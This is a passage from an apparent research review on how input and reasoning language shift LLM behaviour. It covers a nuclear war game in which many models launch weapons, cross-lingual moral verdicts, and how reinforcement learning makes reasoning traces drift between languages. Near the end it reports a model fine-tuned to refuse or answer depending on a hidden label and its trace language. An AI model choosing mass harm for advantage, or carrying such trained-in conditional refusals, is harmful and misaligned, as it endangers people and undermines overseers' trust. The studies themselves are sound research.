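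Launching carries no risk in this game, so a model that declines is not showing the risk aversion that r measures. In the desperate scenario, a model that declines accepts near-certain defeat. The decision tests what harm a model will do for a better result, which makes it closer to the footbridge dilemma than to a bet.

Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. The results therefore describe moves in a game and may not predict the advice a model would give in a real crisis. In the replies that Touchent reproduces, the models that refused to launch chose level 8 rather than peace.

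On 1 March 2026, Touchent ran nine models in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of model, language and scenario. These are the shares of runs that ended in a launch in English and Japanese:

| Model | Desperate, English / Japanese | Balanced, English / Japanese | Dominant, English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
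| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% / 97% | 88% / 97% | 79% / 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% / 93% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% / 93% | 83% / 93% | 100% / 87% |

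In the balanced and dominant scenarios together, the three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 English runs and 5 of 180 Japanese runs. Sonnet made 40 of the 52 English launches. Opus never launched in English in either scenario, so Japanese could not lower its rate there, but in the desperate scenario its rate was about half as high in Japanese as in English. Outside the Claude family, only Gemini Pro showed a clear drop.

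French and Portuguese affected models differently. In the dominant scenario, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% in English to 0% in French and 17% in Portuguese, while Gemini Pro's rose from 53% to 100% in both. In the balanced scenario, Opus launched in 30% of Portuguese runs and in none of the English ones. Switching away from English therefore doesn't make models more restrained in general.

Touchent found no language effect in the other five models, but four of them launched almost every time, which could hide a sensitivity to language. In the balanced scenario, Japanese cut Sonnet's odds of launching by a factor of 70, from 14:1 in favour to 5:1 against. If the same factor applied to a model that launches 99.99% of the time in English, it would still launch more than 99% of the time in Japanese, and 30 runs would be too few to detect the change. This can't explain the result for Gemini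 Flash, which declined in about a fifth of its English runs in the dominant scenario and launched slightly more often in Japanese.

### Changing only the reasoning instruction

To separate input language from reasoning language, Touchent ran Sonnet in the dominant scenario with an added instruction to think, reason and write all its internal analysis in either English or Japanese. Each condition had 30 runs, with these launch rates:

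| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

With the English prompt, naming Japanese instead of English as the reasoning language reduced the number of runs with a launch from 28 to 11. Mistranslation can't explain this drop, because the rest of the prompt was identical. By the measures Li and colleagues used for moral verdicts, the effect of the reasoning language is 64.5 percentage points and the effect of the input language is 21.5.

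The input language can also affect launches, so Touchent's conclusion that only the reasoning language drives the effect is too strong. When the model had to reason in English, changing the prompt to Japanese made no reliable difference. But when it had to reason in Japanese, the same change cut launches from 37% to 7%, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

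A bigger problem is that the added instruction by itself affected how often Sonnet launched. With the ordinary English prompt, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese barely changed it, at 37%. The pattern was similar with the Japanese prompt, where Sonnet launched in 0% of runs without the instruction, 7% when told to reason in Japanese and 80% when told to reason in English.

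The experiment may therefore show that telling Sonnet to analyse in English makes it more willing to launch, not that Japanese restrains it. Touchent suggests that the instruction pushes the model towards strategic optimisation when it names English. Alternatively, any demand for thorough analysis may have this effect, and reasoning in Japanese may cancel it. A condition that asks for thorough analysis without naming a language would help distinguish these explanations.

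The test also covers only one model in one scenario, and Touchent did not repeat it with Gemini Pro, the obvious model to try next. Sonnet launched in 40% of ordinary English runs of this scenario, so a modest influence in either direction could change many of its decisions. In the everyday conflicts that Li and colleagues studied, by contrast, the older Claude Sonnet 4's average verdict shifted by only a few points when the reasoning language changed.

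It is also uncertain whether Sonnet reasoned in the language it was told to use. Touchent could see only the visible reply and acknowledges that a model may first reason in another language without showing it. The two-by-two comparison shows that naming a different language in the instruction changed Sonnet's decisions, but not that the language of the trace caused the change.

### Moral words in the replies

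Each reply included a field labelled "reasoning", which Touchent searched for moral terms, references to human suffering and words such as "disproportionate". In the dominant scenario, Sonnet used at least one of these in 80% of its Japanese replies, 93% of its French ones and 43% of its English ones. In a typical English reply, Sonnet called launching the dominant strategy because it removed all uncertainty. In a Japanese reply, it declined to launch because there was no reason to "pay the moral cost", although the prompt had not mentioned one.

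Opus showed a similar contrast in the desperate scenario, averaging 1.0 moral terms per reply in Japanese and 0.2 in English. The most common Japanese moral term was *dōgi* (moral duty), which appeared in 37% of the Japanese replies. The Japanese word for defeat appeared in 80% of them, often because Opus was accepting that Alpha would lose. The English equivalent appeared in only 3% of the English replies.

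Moral words were also associated with restraint within a single language. In the dominant scenario, 13 of Sonnet's 30 English replies contained a word from the list. Sonnet launched in just one of those 13, compared with 11 of the 17 replies without such a word. Touchent takes this as a sign that the words reflect a way of reasoning rather than a justification added afterwards, but concedes that it doesn't prove cause.

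The format of the replies counts against that interpretation. The prompt asked for a message, the number of the chosen action, the target, and the reasoning, in that order. A model that followed this format wrote the number before any moral argument, so the argument could explain the choice but could not have influenced it. Any reasoning that influenced the choice must have come earlier, in a hidden trace or in the model's internal computation. In this report's terms, the "reasoning" field is part of the answer, not a trace.

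The word list has problems too. Touchent compiled it after reading the replies and describes the analysis as exploratory. It includes words such as "excessive", which a model would naturally use to explain why it had not launched, so the choice of words alone would produce some association with restraint. The Japanese list also contains the ordinary word for "sacrifice", but the English list has no equivalent, which may inflate the difference between the languages.

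The models did not always use moral language when they showed restraint. Gemini Pro's Japanese replies that declined to launch gave as reasons that conventional forces were enough and a nuclear strike was strategically unnecessary, without mentioning victims. Sonnet's French replies mostly described the destruction as gratuitous or disproportionate, while half of its Japanese replies mentioned the harm to people.

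Touchent proposes an explanation for the Japanese results based on the prefix *hibaku*, which marks something as exposed to the atomic bomb. Japanese speakers attach it to people, pianos, streetcars, buildings and trees, where English needs a longer phrase. Several of these compounds have articles in the Japanese Wikipedia but not in the English one. A model trained on such text might link nuclear weapons with their victims more strongly when it works in Japanese. If the model has to reason in Japanese to reach those associations, this would also fit with reasoning language having a larger effect than input language.

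The replies contain little direct support for this idea. The Japanese name of Hiroshima appears once in 8,646 replies across all languages, and Touchent reports no mention of the bomb's survivors. Touchent argues that the associations affect the tone of the reasoning without appearing in it as stated facts. That could be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test with the replies alone. The explanation also doesn't account for why Gemini Flash showed no such restraint in Japanese, or why Sonnet also stopped launching in the dominant scenario in French.

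## Explanations for the shifts in judgment

A model may condemn someone in English but excuse them in Chinese because, in Chinese, it draws on different texts, has a higher threshold for blame, reasons less, adopts a different persona or reads a slightly different story. These explanations predict different results, but several could be true at once, and no experiment so far fully separates them.

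### Associations in each language's texts

Models learn from text which ideas go together, and these associations may differ between languages. If those differences cause the shifts, their direction should depend on both the language and the topic. Touchent's nuclear game roughly fits this prediction, since Gemini Pro launched less often in Japanese and more often in French and Portuguese. But almost any pattern would fit unless someone measures the associations in the training text beforehand.

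Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for passages that matched the model's moral reasoning word for word. Only about 3% of the tokens in its English responses matched, so the model was mostly not copying. When a match had a web address, the page was usually in the same language as the response (97% for English, 89% for Chinese, 85% for Spanish). But a search for exact Chinese phrases will mostly find Chinese pages, so this doesn't show that the model draws on Chinese ideas when it reasons in Chinese.

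Researchers also used nearly 265,000 decisions by several models to test which moral words in a scenario were associated with approval. In English, Russian and Chinese, models approved more often when a scenario contained words about care and fairness, and less often when it contained words about loyalty, authority or sanctity. Approval was associated with words about loyalty in Hindi and words about authority in Spanish. These differences fit the idea that each language has its own associations, but the researchers had translated their word lists from English, and translation errors could produce similar differences. The match between English and Chinese also makes it less likely that different associations explain why models are more lenient in Chinese.

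### A higher bar for blame

If a model only becomes less severe, its verdicts should shift in one direction on all kinds of stories, and its moral priorities should stay in the same order. Li and colleagues found that the order of priorities was stable when models switched to Chinese, but their estimates of severity, the constants in their regressions, did not shift consistently in one direction. Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowered the constant in seven of the nine models when the Reddit posts were in English, but raised it in seven of the nine when the same posts were in Chinese. Only Ernie's constant fell in both cases.

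Yet eight of the nine models condemned fewer people when they reasoned in Chinese about the Chinese versions. Unless some of the published figures are wrong, a model with a higher constant can condemn fewer people only if it also weighs individual concerns differently. A change in severity therefore describes Ernie well but most of the other models poorly, and it doesn't explain what caused the change in Ernie.

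### Shorter or weaker reasoning

A model that reasons briefly may stop before it considers the points against the person it is judging. If so, the shift should shrink when traces are equally long and be largest in languages the model handles badly. Li and colleagues found that verdicts were more likely to differ when the English and Chinese traces differed more in length, even after accounting for how similar the texts were in meaning. However, the difficulty of a dilemma could cause both the difference in length and the difference in verdict.

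Weak reasoning is a better explanation for odd verdicts in Hindi or Swahili than in Chinese, which many models handle well. Random mistakes would also flip verdicts in both directions about equally often, but about two thirds of the flips Li and colleagues observed between English and Chinese reasoning were towards leniency. A simple test of this explanation would be to limit English traces to various lengths and see whether shorter ones produce more lenient verdicts.

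### Personas and translations

The instruction that Li and colleagues used includes a native-speaker persona, which could itself cause the shift. If it does, a model told that it is a native Chinese speaker should become more lenient even when it reasons in English, but they didn't test that combination. They argue that a persona can't be the whole explanation because verdicts still flip when the persona stays the same and only the story's language changes. That shows that the input language matters, but the persona could still account for the effect they attribute to the reasoning language.

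Two other findings are better evidence against the persona explanation. Touchent's instruction named a reasoning language without mentioning a native speaker, and it still changed how often Claude Sonnet launched. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Nattavudh Powdthavee cites research by Haslett and colleagues on models answering in Mandarin. The models' moral answers were closer to those of Western populations than Chinese ones, and giving the models a Chinese persona reduced this lean only slightly.

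Translation differences could explain part of the effect of input language, though not the effect of reasoning language. One translation used by Li and colleagues turned "frenemy" into the Chinese for "plastic sister", which is idiomatic but may set a different tone. The repeat with Google Translate makes it unlikely that one translator's choices caused the effect, but every translator has to deal with words that have no close equivalent.

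### Whether languages carry traces of institutions

Powdthavee tested a more specific version of the association idea. Where officials routinely demand bribes, people may write about paying bribes as a practical necessity. A model trained on their texts might then judge bribery less harshly in their language. The scenarios covered conduct such as tax evasion, whistleblowing and favouring relatives, with private matters such as deceiving a friend as controls. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, rated the acceptability of each act from 1 to 5 in nine languages. The countries associated with these languages ranged from 89 (Danish) to 23 (Bengali) on Transparency International's index, where a higher score means less perceived corruption. The study varied only the prompt language, so it provides little evidence about reasoning language.

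In the first study, which had 48,128 ratings, the questions stated the institutional issue openly, such as whether it is acceptable to make an informal payment to an official for a permit. Powdthavee averaged each scenario's ratings in each of the nine languages, then calculated the standard deviation of those averages. This standard deviation was 0.188 for the institutional scenarios and 0.200 for the controls, so ratings of institutional scenarios did not differ more between languages. Language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

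In the second study, Powdthavee added ambiguous versions, which described the same situations without saying that an institution had failed. Ratings of the ambiguous versions diverged more between languages than ratings of the controls did (d = 1.11, p = 0.007). The explicit versions did not differ reliably from the controls in this respect (p = 0.14). But the main preregistered comparison, between the ambiguous and explicit versions, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

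Powdthavee suggests that models have learned institutional attitudes from each language, and that alignment training (later training meant to make a model's behaviour acceptable) suppresses them when a prompt contains words such as "bribe". A simpler possibility is that an explicit scenario states that the institution has failed, while an ambiguous one leaves the model to infer whether it has, and these inferences may vary more between languages. Testing the same models before alignment training would help separate these explanations. Translation may also have contributed, because each ambiguous scenario had only one translation per language. The others had two, which would average out some quirks of wording.

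Powdthavee then tested whether languages from countries with more different institutions also produced more different ratings, using indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. These are the correlations across pairs of languages:

| | All nine languages | Without Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scenarios | 0.158 | 0.517 |
| Explicit scenarios | −0.277 | −0.243 |
| Controls | −0.050 | −0.118 |

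The only positive and statistically significant correlation in the table (0.517, p = 0.033) leaves out Chinese, which Powdthavee decided to exclude after seeing the results. The Chinese ratings were close to the Danish ones and far from the Hindi ones, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Powdthavee attributes this to Western-leaning alignment training and to political moderation in DeepSeek's model, and treats the result without Chinese as a hypothesis for a new study. Hindi doesn't fully fit the hypothesis either, because it produced the most permissive ratings even though Bengali had the lowest institutional score. The results are compatible with the idea that languages carry traces of institutions, but are far from establishing it.

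### The language of internal computation

All these explanations assume that a model does something different internally when it writes in another language. Researchers have examined this with a method called the logit lens. A model's last layer produces a list of numbers, h, which the model compares with a stored vector u for every token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the more probable the token:

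P(token) ∝ exp(u · h)

The logit lens applies the same formula to the numbers from an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there and produced a word.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate layers into word predictions, to Meta's Llama-2 models. Their training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One task was to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word, which became more probable only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. English was the most probable language from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese was in the last ten.

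Wendler and colleagues propose that the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. They don't go as far as saying that the model thinks in English and translates at the end, because most of the information in the middle layers had no direct bearing on the next word.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended this work to whole sentences. English equivalents appeared in the internal layers of Gemma 2, a model trained mainly on English, for 71% of the words it wrote in Mandarin. The figure was 41% for Aya 23, which was built for 23 languages. English equivalents appeared mainly for nouns and verbs, which carry most of the meaning, and in some models rarely for grammatical words.

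They also added a vector for a topic, such as animals, to the model's internal numbers while it wrote. Vectors made from English sentences generally steered the writing towards the topic better than vectors made from sentences in the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out, finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it.

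Other research supports a mixture of shared and language-specific representations. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found that models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages, and suggests that their common internal language may consist of concepts, not English words. According to research reviewed in *I play of the cello* (2026), similar languages share more of their representations, and the bias can favour languages other than English that are overrepresented in training.

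The language-specific part of a model's internal numbers is hard to isolate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which these numbers change when the same maths problem appears in another language, then removed them. In three of four models, this cut the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original numbers to recognise the language from at or near 100% to between 24% and 36%. But a new classifier trained on the edited numbers recognised the language over 99.7% of the time, so information about language is spread well beyond the removed directions.

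Editing these directions can also change the language a model writes in. The edit that most improved the maths score of Qwen2.5-7B raised it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of replies in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of replies that were both correct and in the requested language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Punglia and colleagues got similar gains in accuracy without editing by using worked examples in English or Chinese in the prompt, which also made models answer in that language.

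### How much the written language can matter

Shared concepts would help explain why changing the reasoning language left about four in five moral verdicts unchanged in Li and colleagues' tests. A model reasoning in Chinese can probably still use much of what it learned from English, which limits how much the choice of language can change its conclusions.

The written language can still matter because the model reads its own trace. A Chinese trace might describe a mother's rule with a word that suggests duty, and an English trace with one that suggests control, even if both words came from nearly the same internal concept. Over a long trace, such small differences could add up and change the verdict.

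The internal experiments used fairly small models and simple tasks, and none tested moral verdicts. Researchers could test more directly whether internal representations affect verdicts by shifting a model's internal representation towards Chinese while keeping its trace in English. If the verdicts changed, the written words couldn't be the only cause.

### Comparing models with bilingual people

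The leniency of models in Chinese resembles the foreign-language effect in people, but the human explanations depend on conditions that models mostly don't meet.

A model has no childhood language, so the nearest equivalent to a native language is the one it learned most from, usually English. Ernie's large shift in Chinese is evidence against unfamiliarity with the language as the cause, but it isn't conclusive because Baidu may have trained Ernie on a lot of English.

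People's judgments seem to depend on whether a language is foreign, not on which language it is. Models show no such regularity, as Gemini Pro's launch rates illustrate. Models can also shift in the opposite direction from people. In a foreign language, people become more willing to do harm for a better outcome, but in Touchent's desperate scenario Claude Opus became less willing in Japanese.

Explanations based on human emotion are hard to apply to models because nobody has shown that models feel anything comparable. A weaker explanation could be that text in some languages expresses less emotion, but Claude's Japanese replies used more moral words than its English ones.

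The effort explanation doesn't transfer well from people to models either. A person may slow down over an unfamiliar word, but a model does about the same amount of computation for each token in any language, so extra difficulty would have to show up as more tokens or more mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that people took longer in a foreign language, but in Li and colleagues' study, the Chinese traces were, if anything, shorter than the English ones.

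Geipel and colleagues' explanation, based on access to norms, applies best to models because they also learn norms from text in particular languages. However, people using a foreign language seem to lose some access to their norms, while a model that switches to Chinese may draw on different ones.

A proper test would vary which language is the model's strongest. Researchers could train two otherwise similar models, one mostly on English and one mostly on Chinese, then give both the same stories and change only the reasoning language. If unfamiliarity causes leniency, the English-trained model should become more lenient in Chinese and the Chinese-trained model more lenient in English. If associations in Chinese text cause it, both should be more lenient in Chinese.

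The test should also include several languages with different amounts of training text, reasoning traces of similar length, and stories reworded within one language as a baseline. Process dissociation, the method used with bilingual people, could show whether a model gives more weight to outcomes or less weight to avoiding harm.

### Whether a shift is a fault

One argument for equal verdicts across languages is that users can't see that the same question would have received a different answer in another language. Li and colleagues note that most safety evaluation is in English, so a developer may approve a model whose behaviour changes in other languages. They also warn that people could exploit the differences, for example by asking in whichever language gives the most permissive answer. Language is also a poor guide to someone's circumstances, since a Spanish speaker may live in Madrid,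 Lima or Chicago.

The case for local adaptation is that some moral questions have different answers in different places. Powdthavee draws on the economic theory of the second best, which holds that rules designed for working institutions can do harm where those institutions have failed. For example, evading taxes that officials steal is morally different from evading taxes that pay for hospitals. Customs about family and hospitality also vary. Models trained mostly on English might reach uniform verdicts by applying English speakers' norms everywhere, and Powdthavee worries that alignment training already reduces variation that could make their judgments locally acceptable.

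A shift counts as adaptation, though, only if it follows local norms, and the evidence that these shifts do is weak. Farid and colleagues found few links between models' choices in a language and the values of its speakers. Jinnai's model got slightly worse at judging Japanese scenarios after it learned to reason in Japanese. The tax example depends on facts about a country, which a user can state in any language, so it supports paying attention to circumstances more than changing the verdict with the language. Language may be a useful clue when a question about manners gives no other context, but local custom does not seem relevant to deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

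### Training for the same answer in every language

Developers who want consistency can train for it directly. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, did so for maths with reinforcement learning, using 1,000 English questions and no answer key. The model translated each question into other languages itself and answered every version 32 times. It then received a reward for each answer based on how common that answer was across all the languages:

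reward(y) = log q(y), with q(y) = (p₁(y) + … + p_L(y)) / L

Here L is the number of languages, and p₁(y) is the share of answers in the first language that equal y. Suppose there are two languages. In English, 90% of the answers are 18 and 10% are 20. In Telugu, 30% are 18 and 70% are 20. The average share is 60% for 18 and 40% for 20, so the reward is −0.51 for 18 and −0.92 for 20. Training therefore pushes the Telugu answers towards 18. If the reward used only the Telugu answers, it would be higher for 20, and the model would become more confident in that answer.

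Average accuracy on grade-school maths rose by 7.8 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 21.7 points for one with 14 billion. But the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%. For that model, rewarding agreement with the English answers alone worked slightly better than using all the languages.

The method would be riskier for moral verdicts than for maths, where agreement between languages is often a sign that an answer is right. Moral verdicts may agree across languages because of a shared bias, which rewarding agreement would strengthen. Using English as the target would spread the English verdict to every other language. Elhady and colleagues leave tasks without checkable answers to future work. Their reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model could learn to give the same verdict in every language while still giving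 different reasons for it in its traces.

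## How reinforcement learning changes the language of the trace

Reinforcement learning can change the language a model reasons in even when the reward depends only on the final answer. If traces in one language lead to correct answers more often than traces in another, training makes that language more common. The model may mix languages within one trace or switch entirely to a different one. Researchers call a gradual change like this language drift.

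Between 2017 and 2020, years before reasoning models existed, several groups rewarded pairs of dialogue agents for completing a task together, such as dividing up a set of objects. As the agents got better at the task, their messages drifted away from ordinary English.

### Scoring a group of traces

A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. Each attempt earns a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it is than the rest of the group:

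advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Although this formula has no term for language, making a trace more likely also makes its words more likely, including words that did not help produce the right answer. If a successful English trace happens to contain the Chinese word for "therefore", training makes the model more likely to write that word in similar places.

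Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four of the traces mix English and Chinese, and three of those reach the correct answer. The other four are entirely in English, and two of those reach it. Five of the eight answers are correct, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each trace with a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = 0.77, and each trace with a wrong one has (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29.

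| | Correct | Wrong | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-language traces | 3 × 0.77 | 1 × −1.29 | +1.03 |
| English traces | 2 × 0.77 | 2 × −1.29 | −1.03 |

When a trace that mixes languages earns more reward than one in English, reinforcement learning makes the model slightly more likely to mix languages on similar problems.

One extra correct answer could easily be luck. Over thousands of problems, lucky differences mostly cancel out, while the effects of a real difference in accuracy add up. Problems the model always or never solves have no effect, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The trace therefore shifts towards whatever language leads to more correct answers on problems the model solves some of the time.

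### Why a rare language spreads slowly

How fast a style spreads also depends on how common it already is. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed an idealised model with a fixed set of ways to respond. Training changes only how often the model uses each one. The share w of each style depends on a score η, and a higher score means a larger share:

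wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + … + exp(η_N))

During training, the score of style i changes at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

Here rᵢ is the average reward for that style and R is the average reward over all the model's responses. A style becomes more common when rᵢ is above R and less common when it is below. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, with enough training, every style that earns less than the highest reward disappears.

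The factor wᵢ slows the rise of rare styles. Suppose mixed-language traces are correct 75% of the time and English ones 50%. If the model uses each style half the time, R is 0.625, and the score for mixing rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. If only 1% of traces are mixed, R is 0.5025, and the rate is 0.01 × 0.2475, or about 0.0025. Mixing has the same accuracy advantage in both cases, but its score rises about 25 times more slowly in the second because the model rarely tries it. This would help explain why rewards for reasoning in Japanese had so little effect on Jinnai's first model, which almost never reasoned in Japanese.

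In the same analysis, if two styles share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead. A model could therefore come to reason mostly in English because it began with more English, even if its Chinese traces were just as accurate.

In a real model, the styles are not fixed. Training also changes how well the model reasons in each language, and the model gets more practice in the languages it uses more.

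### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of language mixing is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on examples of good traces, so that it would be free to find ways of reasoning that people might not have shown it. The model wrote 16 outputs for each problem and earned rewards for a correct answer and for placing its thinking between the required markers, regardless of what the thinking contained.

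Over 10,400 training steps, its score on a maths competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its traces were often hard to read, and some combined English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues suggest that it mixed them because the base model had learned mainly from text in those two languages. In terms of the idealised model, both languages were common enough at the start for training to strengthen either one.

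The model's choice of English words changed too. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with checking one's work, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong". These words appeared five to seven times as often at the end of training as at the start, though part of this rise may come from longer traces. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Training did not directly reward the use of any of these words. The model presumably used them more because it was more often correct when it checked for errors.

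GRPO includes one term that discourages such changes, a penalty that grows as the model's outputs become less typical of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model. If that copy writes in plain English, the model loses some reward for moving away from plain English. But for R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues gave the penalty a small weight (0.001) and replaced the reference with the newest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow a change within each 400-step period, but it could not keep the model using the language it started with.

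### Rewarding one language

To make R1 easier to read, Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of clear, conversational thinking. In the reinforcement learning that followed, they added a language consistency reward, an extra reward for keeping the trace in one chosen language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

They added this directly to the other rewards. The eight traces from earlier show how the two kinds of reward interact. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, English is the target language, and the mixed traces are 90% English. The mixed traces then average 0.75 points for correctness and 0.9 for language, a total of 1.65. The English traces average 0.5 and 1, a total of 1.5, so mixing still earns more. If the mixed traces were only 60% English, their total would be 1.35, less than that of the English traces.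 The totals are equal when the mixed traces are 75% English, because the share of foreign words then equals the gain in accuracy. This kind of reward therefore discourages heavy mixing more than the occasional foreign word that helps the model find the answer.

The balance is different on problems that the model always solves. Suppose all eight answers are correct, four of the traces are 90% English and the other four are entirely English. The rewards are 1.9 and 2, with a mean of 1.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are −1 and +1, about as large as those that separated right answers from wrong ones in the original example. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a small difference in language into a strong push towards English, so training discourages even light mixing on easy problems.

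Guo and colleagues tested the language reward by training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. The model's traces stayed consistent in language throughout training with the reward but became steadily less consistent without it. The reward left performance on a maths benchmark about the same and made performance on a coding benchmark slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this small loss because people prefer traces they can read.

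This comparison is stronger evidence than R1-Zero's traces alone, because only the reward differed. It shows that reinforcement learning on outcomes can weaken a model's habit of keeping to one language, but not why. Mixed traces may have led to correct answers more often, or the language may have drifted because the reward didn't discourage mixing. The slight loss in coding fits the first explanation, and the unchanged maths score fits the second.

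The reward did not solve the problem for every language. Guo and colleagues report that mixing still appeared often late in training, especially when the problems were in several languages. The finished R1 may also reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

### Training in Chinese that removes Chinese

A developer who wants a model to reason in Chinese might try reinforcement learning on Chinese problems. In one experiment, this had the opposite effect. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, took Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, and trained separate copies on maths problems in English, Chinese or German. Some copies learned through GRPO and others through fine-tuning on worked solutions. The researchers then gave each copy 500 maths problems in several languages and measured how often it reasoned in the language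 of the question:

| Training | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 99.4% | 91.4% | 94.5% |
| Reinforcement learning in English | 99.9% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Reinforcement learning in Chinese | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning in German | 99.7% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning in Chinese | 99.7% | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuning in German | 94.2% | 85.5% | 99.1% |

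After reinforcement learning on Chinese problems, the model no longer kept to Chinese on any Chinese question. Training on German problems had the same effect on German questions. For example, when asked in German about a maths club's cake sale, the base model answered in German and got it wrong. The model trained on German problems worked in English, apart from German nouns such as *Kekse* (biscuits), and got it right.

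The way GRPO compares traces may explain why German disappeared. The base model already strayed from the question's language on about 9% of Chinese questions and 5% of German ones. It solved 49% of the maths problems when they were in English, 39% in Chinese and 16% in German. When it trained on German problems, a few attempts in each batch were probably in English, and these were probably correct more often than the German ones. Training would then have made English more common until it replaced German.

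The same explanation applies to the model trained only on English problems, which still reasoned in Chinese on 89% of Chinese questions. It almost always answered its training questions in English, so English and Chinese traces did not compete within its groups, and nothing in training favoured either language on Chinese questions. English could replace Chinese when the model was trained on Chinese questions because traces in the two languages then competed.

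When a model is fine-tuned on example solutions, the examples determine the language of its trace. If a solution is in Chinese, the model learns to reproduce it word for word, even if it would have done better in English. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces, so training can shift it toward a language that works better.

The change also spread beyond the training language. The copy trained on Chinese problems stopped reasoning in German, although it had trained on no German problems. It apparently learned something like "reason in English", whatever the language of the question.

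An instruction to use the language of the question did not reliably reverse the change. With it, the model trained in Chinese reasoned in Chinese on 99.6% of Chinese questions, but the model trained in German reasoned in German on 0.0% of German questions. Adding a reward for consistency brought both figures to nearly 100%, but accuracy fell. All these measurements come from one small base model, and a larger model that reasons almost as well in Chinese as in English might keep reasoning in Chinese.

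### A language that no reward mentions

In these experiments, researchers had to infer that one language spread because it led to better answers. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which they knew this in advance. They used multiple-choice questions, each with a label that read either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The labels had nothing to do with the content of the questions. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, to respond in two ways:

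- When it reasoned in English, it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B.
- When it reasoned in Chinese, it answered questions labelled B correctly and refused those labelled A.

The original model wrote traces in English and then translated them into Chinese, so that the reasoning would be similar in both languages. For refusals, the trace stayed the same and only the final answer was replaced. After fine-tuning, the model followed the intended pattern in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the language and the label. It reasoned in Chinese on about two fifths of the questions, whichever label they had.

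The researchers then applied GRPO for 200 steps, using only questions labelled B. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the language of the trace did not affect it. These are the averages over three runs:

| | Chinese traces, before | Chinese traces, after | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions labelled B (used in training) | 42% | 97% | 38% | 87% |
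| Questions labelled A (not used) | 40% | 95% | 55% | 11% |

The model came to reason almost always in Chinese because that was the only language in which it answered questions labelled B. It hardly needed to learn anything else. Before training, it was correct on 88% of the B questions when it reasoned in Chinese. Increasing its use of Chinese from 42% to 97%, with no other change, would have brought its accuracy to about 0.97 × 88% = 85%, close to the 87% it achieved.

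The penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the switch, though its weight was 40 times larger than in R1-Zero's training and Barzdukas and colleagues kept the reference fixed. A rough calculation suggests why. If the writing within each language stays the same, moving from 42% to 97% Chinese costs

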